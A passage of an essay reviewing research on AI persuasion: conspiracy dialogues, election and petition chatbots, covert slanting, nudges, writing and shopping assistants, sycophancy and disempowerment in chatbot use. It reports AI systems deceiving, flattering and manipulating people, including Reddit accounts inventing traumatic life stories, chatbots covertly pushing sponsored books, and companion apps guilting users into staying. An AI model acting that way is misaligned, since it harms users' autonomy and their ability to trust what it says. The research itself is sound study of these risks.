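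### Correcting and spreading false beliefs

Conversation with AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered them with evidence. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Discussing the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't been discussed also fell.

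A 20% fall takes someone who was 80% sure down to 64%, and most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the needs that draw people to conspiracy theories remain. He compares these theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry.

*Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The estimated reduction is still about 20%. The researchers did this reanalysis themselves, but they have published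 the data and code so that others can check it.

Two further experiments tested what the effect depends on. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the experiment on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't require special trust in AI.

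AI can also spread conspiracy theories in this way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance. The experiment had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in theirs. However, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

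In another experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points when told to argue for them, but still lowered belief by 11 points when told to argue against them. Part of the difference arose because GPT-4o failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did argue for one, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without the accuracy instruction.

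So false claims helped here, though they had not in the *Levers* study. This is probably because most policy questions have plenty of true facts on both sides, while few support the claim that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals. But the AI also misled people with true facts, picking suggestive ones and leaving out their context, much as the landlords' chatbot did with its forty. Even in the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

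### Opinions and actions

All this evidence concerns what people say they believe. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined their actions, in two experiments that collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions, on subjects like child poverty and facial recognition, without revealing this aim. To sign, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

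The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants talked to the AI for only about seven minutes. The control group discussed neutral topics such as recycling and was not encouraged to sign, so some of the increase may come from people who signed mainly because they were asked.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not also collect the most signatures, although they should have if changing opinions leads people to act. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. By a standard approximation, they are compatible with true correlations anywhere from −0.5 to 0.55 in the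 first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so they do not show that the effects are unrelated.

The direct comparison of strategies is more convincing. In the second experiment, prompting the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for asking people to plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the chatbot combine all the techniques. How much people said they had learned also closely tracked the changes in opinion but not the changes in signing. The first experiment had shown the same pattern, and the researchers registered this analysis in advance for the second.

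The theory that AI persuades people by giving them facts therefore holds for opinions but not for actions. Fact-based conversations produced many more signatures than the control conversations, but other techniques worked at least as well, so something besides information must account for much of the effect.

One explanation is that the conversations affected people differently. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A tenant who already opposes the flat payment doesn't need more facts against it, but she may not sign a petition until someone asks her. Someone who moves from opposing a petition to being neutral has changed his opinion a great deal but still has no reason to sign.

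This also limits what the contests between AI and human experts can show. A chatbot that beats debaters at changing opinions may not be the best at getting people to act, and a study of opinions alone would miss its effect on the actions of people who already agree. The petition experiments are limited too, because participants were paid to talk to the chatbot and signing took little effort. Getting someone to change their diet or get vaccinated may be much harder.

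## How much persuasion survives outside experiments

Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot about politics, but a campaign has to find voters who will listen without being paid, and its rivals are talking to the same voters. AI's influence on a real election or consultation therefore depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation, how much it changes their views, how much of that change lasts and what they hear from the other side.

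### From one conversation to a whole electorate

The first three of these quantities multiply:

*shift in average opinion = share of people reached × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts*

In the 2026 policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with AI shifted people's opinions by 12.9 points at first, but only 1.9 points of that shift remained five to ten months later. If 5% of a city's voters had such a conversation, the city's average opinion would shift by about 0.65 points straight afterwards (0.05 × 12.9), with about 0.1 points remaining after five to ten months (0.05 × 1.9). A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before polling day, though these figures measure shifts in opinion rather than votes.

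The calculation assumes that the people reached resemble those in the experiments. Voters who agree to chat with a campaign's software probably include many supporters, whose opinions can't shift as far in the campaign's favor. The campaign may still gain from talking to them. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots on real petitions, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the petition.

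Opposing messages reduce the total. If a rival campaign has equally effective conversations with 3% of voters, it cancels 0.39 of the 0.65 points, assuming the effects add. A direct reply may do more. After AI had strengthened people's belief in a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues reversed the effect with later corrections. But opponents can only correct claims they know about, and they can't see what a chatbot tells a voter in private.

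### Experiments during real elections

Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring votes by testing chatbots on people choosing between real candidates. Their experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025, covered the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points.

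The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. According to David Rand, a senior author of the study, in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about one in 25 Americans switched, as did about one in ten Canadians and Poles. If 5% of American voters had such a conversation and one in 25 of them switched, 0.2% of all votes would switch. Each vote that moves directly from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two, so the margin would move by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race.

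Even this estimate is probably too high. Only a third of the American effect remained after a month, and if the switched votes faded at the same rate, the margin would move by about 0.13 points. Rand warns that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". The participants came from online gig-work platforms and knew in advance they would be talking to AI, so the experiments don't show how many voters would start such a conversation on their own, or how they would react if they weren't told they were talking to AI.

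The American result is also much smaller than the shifts of around 10 points that chatbots have produced on policy questions. One likely reason is that most Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, whereas few people have a settled view on, say, the design of a housing benefit. If so, AI will have more influence on obscure decisions than on famous candidates.

### The price of attention

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message before she can accept it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) took both steps into account to find out whether chatbots could persuade large numbers of voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigning.

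They began with survey experiments on the second step. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes the first, on immigration. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher gave a personal reason for supporting a policy. Others talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which either posed as a human or identified itself as AI. Participants rated the policy immediately and again five weeks later. The chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had paid attention to them.

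The researchers then simulated the cost of a campaign. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that they estimated a chatbot would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The saving is useful but modest, given that a chatbot can write a reply for almost nothing.

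The saving is modest because the campaign still has to pay for attention:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to take part ÷ share of participants persuaded*

Suppose it costs $6 in advertising to get one voter into a conversation, and one conversation in ten persuades the voter. Each persuaded voter then costs $60, even if the software is free. A better model that persuaded one voter in five would cut the cost to $30. But if voters also grew tired of chatbots and it took $12 to attract each one, the cost would return to $60.

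Models have improved since that estimate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The estimate of $48 to $75 is therefore probably too high for today's best models, if getting people's attention still costs the same. Survey experiments can't show whether it does, because they pay people to take part.

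### AI in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, most of the money campaigns spent on these tools went on AI-generated advertisements. AI produces the pictures and voices, but unlike in the experiments' conversations, everyone sees the same fixed message and nobody can question it.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, counted close to 300 AI-generated political advertisements and put spending on them at more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan won even though one advertisement showed him plotting with allies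 inside a Trojan horse, under a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM".

Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that such ads may have failed because they were so often absurd, and that successful ads tend to be true stories told by real people. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any of the ads' messages. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, also found none of them memorable, though he thought they were useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes.

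These are reasonable explanations, but election results alone can't show that the advertisements had no effect. Republicans lost heavily almost everywhere, and some of them might have lost by more without the advertisements. The results also provide little evidence about persuasive conversation, because chatbots in experiments persuade people mainly with large amounts of relevant information, which a thirty-second cartoon about a wooden horse doesn't contain.

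CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that some campaigns use to exchange text messages with voters, based on material the campaign has approved. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican district in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI", because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

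The blog post *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of every 100,000 targeted voters, 1,700 replied and at most 340 stayed that long. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average among the targeted voters would have moved by only 0.22 points. These figures come from a single campaign, and the reply rate would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for texts from human volunteers.

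Far more people asked a chatbot their own questions. Survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the wording, according to Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). For that study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same questions to their own accounts in the last days of the campaign, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two other AI models, which were not told the memory setting, then rated the slant of each answer.

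With memory on, answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial difference in their tone or sources. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary, and they measure the answers, not their effect on anyone's vote. They suggest that ordinary use is more likely to confirm people's existing views than to change them. If Democrats and Republicans each moved a little further towards their own side, the average wouldn't change, but the distance between them would grow.

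### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade people but calls this the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's persuasive power for the foreseeable future, for both good and bad purposes.

Tadepalli goes further and says that success in studies has not translated into influence in the real world at all. He argues that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants volunteer their attention, whereas people may turn a real canvasser away at the door. Participants also read long messages and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and their willingness to take part suggests to him that they don't hold their opinions very firmly.

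He also points to covert foreign campaigns, whose organisers had strong motives and few scruples. When OpenAI first reported on five such operations that had used its models, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads beyond its original accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The pattern was similar in the 2026 midterms, when three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles, CNA reports, citing the analysis firm Graphika.

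Tadepalli's argument from the polls is weaker. He reasons that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, since they bought most of the AI advertisements. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and an error that large would hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. His argument is also about fixed advertisements, while the studies he sets out to challenge are about conversations.

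The sceptics are right about campaigns, which have to find their audience. But hundreds of millions of people already open a popular chatbot every week, so a company that runs one could slant its replies without having to buy anyone's attention.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Joshua Kalla, a political scientist who also worked on the cost estimate, tested a slanted chatbot of this kind in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot he had built to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

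Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 25 on a 100-point scale, they would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

The covert effect may well be zero. A rough calculation, which assumes three equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier opinions, suggests that chance alone could move the result by about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction. The true effect could therefore be as large as about 0.12, a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for earlier opinions would narrow the range.

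Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. His experiment is the best evidence for the sceptics, since it removes the problem of finding an audience and he still found very little persuasion. The experiment is also much closer to ordinary use than a single paid conversation.

The effect may have been this small because people heard the arguments and weren't persuaded, or because they hardly ever brought the policy up. Suppose the covert argument, whenever it happened, had the same effect as the open one, 0.36. If only about one person in ten ever raised the topic, the average over the whole group would be 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036, close to the observed 0.034. In that case, the small effect would mainly reflect how rarely the chatbot had a chance to argue, rather than how persuasive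 it was.

A chatbot can have a small average effect on the public and still have a large effect on a consultation. Amina asked the chatbot about the housing benefit herself, as did thousands of others who then wrote to the council. Residents who never raised the subject would pull the city's average effect towards zero, but few of them would send in a submission. If half of the people who wrote in had been moved by 12.9 points just beforehand, the average opinion in the submissions would shift by more than 6 points, while opinion in the city as a whole would barely change.

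The experiment also tested only one economic policy. People talk to chatbots much more often about their health, work and relationships, so a slant on those subjects would have more chances to influence them. Eight weeks is a short time, and research on other media gives some reason to expect a larger effect from longer exposure. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) says that many studies have found powerful effects of repetition on audiences, and that recent long-term studies support the idea that media gradually influence attitudes and behaviour. It cites, among other work, a study by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof of tabloid newspaper campaigns and Euroscepticism in England. However, newspapers can put a subject on the front page every day, while Kalla's chatbot could address its subject only when the user mentioned it.

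The experiment also doesn't cover chatbots that people have come to treat as friends. Researchers could study this with a design like that of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days. Some discussed personal matters and others impersonal ones, by text or by voice. The study measured whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues, and according to its full title, AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. People who come to prefer confiding in AI could also become more willing to accept its political advice, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

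### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had already tried covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in any study. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments, so getting their attention is not an obstacle.

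The researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that passed as ordinary users. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. That comparison is weak because the human rate comes from ordinary commenters, many of whom don't try hard to convince anyone, and because posters were not randomly assigned to receive a human or an AI reply. A delta also records only that the poster said a view had changed. Without ratings before and after, or a later follow-up, we can't tell how much the view changed or for how long.

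The AI accounts could also invent a life story to suit the argument, an advantage over honest commenters. Some claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Part of their success may therefore come from false testimony, which human liars can also give.

These inventions were also the study's worst ethical failing. People discussed painful subjects with someone they wrongly believed had lived through them, and they had no chance to refuse. According to an account by the headset maker VIVE, the faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible, but its opinion was not binding. The researchers revealed the experiment to the forum only after it had ended. They argued that society needed to know whether such deception would work. But Kalla later tested covert persuasion on people who had been recruited for a study, and random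 assignment made his result much more informative than theirs.

### Influence that nobody notices

The main objection to arguing from the lack of visible influence in the midterms is that successful covert persuasion would leave few signs. The Reddit users, for example, didn't discover the experiment for themselves. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the elections may have gone unnoticed, and that people who have been targeted have an incentive to keep quiet about it. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University said that researchers also depend on social media companies for the data they would need.

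The absence of a detected covert operation is stronger evidence that none took place if someone was likely to notice one. Suppose a person starts with even odds that an operation occurred. If investigators would have caught it 80% of the time, finding nothing should lower her estimate from 50% to about 17%. If they would have caught it only 10% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 47%. The lack of detected operations in the midterms is therefore good evidence against a crude flood of fake accounts, and against any effect large enough to swing many races, but very weak evidence against a slight slant in private conversations.

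An experiment by Anthropic shows that an AI's slant can affect even experts without their noticing. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions") reports that 50 professional analysts used the company's Claude Code software to assess an advisory programme at an invented farming cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option their AI agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had to argue convincingly without distorting the data, and back down if the evidence pointed the other way.

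The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance if the agent had no influence. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent contradicted an opinion they already held, and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

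The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so everyday influence may be weaker. The choices were also technical, and few analysts would have had strong feelings about them. Even so, the result differs sharply from Kalla's. His participants could go eight weeks without mentioning the policy, whereas the analysts had to settle each question and were using the agent to do it. The agent had less influence on the final decision to expand the programme, when the analysts had figures to compare with a threshold, but its advice had already helped to determine how they calculated those figures.

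Influence that could have gone undetected isn't evidence that anyone is exerting it, and a theory that treats every election with no visible sign of influence as a sign of hidden persuasion could never be proved wrong. Randomised experiments are the best way to test for hidden influence, because they can measure an effect that none of the participants noticed. So far they suggest that a hidden slant has little effect on political opinions when people use AI casually, but can have a large effect on a decision they have asked the AI to help with.

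## Steering choices without arguing

The analysts in Anthropic's experiment heard reasons for the methods their agents favoured, but software can also steer people without giving reasons. It can put one option first, finish their sentences or agree with whatever they say, often without anyone intending to persuade them. How much this matters for autonomy depends partly on how well it works, and the longest record of evidence on that comes from ordinary nudges.

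### How strong ordinary nudges are

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) found that nudges in experiments changed behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. The average covers 447 results from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). If employees save an average of £100 a month, with a standard deviation of £50, a nudge of that strength would raise the average by £21.50.

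Mertens et al. also found moderate publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are published more often than failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. They combined statistical models that estimate how much more likely successful results are to be published with others that use the tendency of smaller, less precise studies to report larger effects. The corrected average was 0.04, or £2 a month in the savings example, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14.

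The data fitted "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well, although the paper's title is easy to misread as a claim that nudges don't work. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the data favoured an effect by about three to one. They found strong evidence that nudges which only give information have no average effect. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the estimate was 0.12 and the interval ran up to 0.43, so a useful effect remains possible.

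Government trials can avoid this problem. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all 126 trials run by two of the largest American "nudge units", covering 23 million people, so unsuccessful trials were not left out. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

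Publication bias exaggerates effects more when samples are small, because only unusually large gains reach statistical significance. Suppose a nudge really adds 1.4 points, but a trial is so small that its standard error is 4 points. The result will be statistically significant only if the measured gain is at least about 8 points (1.96 × 4). If journals print only significant gains, every published trial will overstate the nudge's effect by a factor of more than five.

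Later work hasn't settled the average. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 review by Hu and colleagues that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, and found an average of 0.27. The figure was 0.29 under one correction for publication bias and 0.004 under another, which may overcorrect. The research blog Data Colada argues that such averages are meaningless, corrected or not, because they mix experiments that have too little in common. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that one nudge can work well in some conditions and fail or backfire in others, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. An official planning an ordinary nudge should probably expect a gain closer to 1 point than 9.

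Small effects can last. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the effect of repeated home energy reports fades by only 10 to 20% a year after the reports stop, whereas most of the effect of a conversation with AI disappeared within ten months. It also cites evidence that nudges work about as well when people know about them, and that their effect depends on whether people already wanted the option. If so, many nudges help people act on preferences they already have, as the chatbots did when they collected petition signatures mainly from supporters.

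### What personalisation might add

Personalising a nudge, like personalising an argument, helps only if people respond differently from one another. It should help most if the nudge backfires on some of them. Suppose a message comparing neighbours' energy use leads half of a city's households to use 6% less and the other half to use 4% more, perhaps because they learn that they were already below average. Total use falls by 1% if the city sends the message to everyone, and by 3% if it sends it only to the first half. A hypernudge could sort households into the two halves based on how each one responds, but only if people respond in predictable ways. The findings of Szaszi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do.

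*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised nudges on 233 students in Beijing dormitories. For five weeks, a chatbot sent each student a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use. One group got the report as text and another as an image. A third got the image plus suggestions a language model wrote from the student's profile, recent consumption and earlier replies.

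The third group used 32.4% less electricity than before the experiment, compared with 14.1% less in the text group and 16.0% less in the image group. For hot water, the savings were 14.1%, 4.3% and 11.5%, in the same order, and chance could explain those differences.

No group received generic advice, so a standard list of tips might have worked just as well. The students supplied their own meter readings, and 169 students remained in the electricity analysis after the researchers excluded those with too many missing or invalid entries. The advantage over the text group reached about 18 percentage points by the second week and then stayed level, although the model kept learning about each student. If the system had become steadily better at steering people, the advantage should have kept growing, unless the students had already switched off everything they could.

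The experiment is therefore good evidence about practical advice but weak evidence about hypernudging. Personal information also did little to make political arguments more persuasive, but neither result shows what a system could do with years of data about someone.

### Writing assistants

A writing assistant can change people's opinions while they are concentrating on their own words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to favour one answer, while a control group wrote without suggestions. All participants then completed a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts. The assistant shifted both the posts and the writers' survey answers towards the view it was set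 up to favour.

Longer suggestions may have more influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-long suggestions affected writers' opinions more than shorter ones did.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how this happens. The participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw. The researchers compare this to how news organisations influence which topics the public considers important. They warn that their work is not strictly causal, so the mechanism is plausible but not established.

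Suppose Amina agrees with five of the ten main arguments for the flat payment and eight of the ten against it. She writes her submission with an assistant that suggests only arguments in favour, and she accepts only those she believes. Her submission makes five points for the flat payment and omits the eight arguments against it that she also agrees with, so it misrepresents her view even though she believes every sentence. If she responds as Jakesch's participants did, her opinion will then move towards what she has written.

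The assistant's selection raises the same problem as the landlords' forty facts, even though Amina endorsed each sentence. She could protect herself by listing her own points before turning on the assistant, but people often use an assistant to avoid that work.

Both experiments used deliberately slanted assistants, so they show what such an assistant can do, but not whether the ones people use every day are slanted. Jakesch's survey came right after the writing task, so it can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

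### Shopping assistants

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose a real e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored" in their own records, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

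Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The last column shows how accurately participants identified the sponsored books. Anyone who had noticed no bias was given a score of zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
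| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Just putting sponsored books first in the chatbot's list raised the share of people who picked one by 4.4 points over the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote about the books. If nobody switched away from a sponsored book, the persuasive chatbot moved half of the people who would have picked an unsponsored book on the search page to a sponsored one (38.8 ÷ 77.6).

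Most participants didn't recognise that they were being persuaded. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although those who did could usually say which books it had favoured. Labels and a warning made no significant difference to what people chose. Hiding the intention made the chatbot about a third less successful, so a seller who hid it would lose some sales.

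Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, which seems too strong because most people in every group took the dollar. The experiment mainly shows how easily a chatbot can steer a choice that people don't care much about.

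The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds once they knew how they had come to choose it. A rough test for manipulation is whether people stand by a choice after learning what influenced it. By that test, the chatbot had manipulated some of its customers, though most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

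An earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), used a hypothetical choice between two products. It found that 36% of people would switch products if the assistant steered them the other way, and that 39% didn't notice the steering. The newer experiment is more convincing because participants chose from a large catalogue and could keep what they chose.

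### Flattery and long goodbyes

A sycophantic chatbot steers people by confirming what they already think, even when it has no product to sell. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice about conflicts with other people. Participants who received the sycophantic advice became less willing to repair the conflict. In two studies, they also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

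The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his sister over their mother's care asks whether he was right to stop calling her. The chatbot could truthfully tell him that he is exhausted and has done more than his share, without asking what the past year has been like for his sister. The researchers offer this narrower focus as a possible explanation, based on an exploratory analysis. They also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and someone who is angry during an experiment may still call his sister later.

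The ratings are worrying because developers use people's ratings to train chatbots. If people prefer flattering replies, training can make a chatbot more flattering even if nobody at the company wants that.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have a more direct commercial reason to hold people's attention. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had GPT play the user on six of these apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 responses from each app, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

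Software played the user, so these conversations show what the apps write, not whether a real person would have stayed. But the tactics closely fit the pressure account of manipulation, because the user can still close the app in a second, but the companion makes leaving feel unkind. The company may not have planned this, since a language model could have picked up clinging goodbyes from fiction. But the company can read the replies, and if it leaves them in because they keep people online, it resembles Baron's reckless manipulator.

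### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show what effects AI can have on people, but not how often those effects occur. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and Claude models screened and rated the conversations.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for Claude confirming doubtful beliefs, users leaving moral judgements to Claude, and users letting Claude take over actions that depend on their values, such as ending a relationship. They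 rated each from "none" to "severe".

The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude, for example, confirmed a delusion or invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were even rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

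Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted because it didn't sound like them. These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it so.

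At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind daily. How much that matters depends on how they are distributed among users. If each user started one conversation a day and the severe cases were spread evenly, each person would have one about every three and a half years. If the same 1% of users had all of them, each of those people would have one about every 13 days. The study rated each conversation separately and didn't track users across conversations, so its results don't show how the cases are distributed.

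Anthropic has an interest in a low figure, and the check on the ratings was lenient. Over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "mild" rating and a "moderate" one count as agreement. But the paper also includes results unfavorable to the company. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say whether Claude, its users or their willingness to confide had changed. They also published their prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis.

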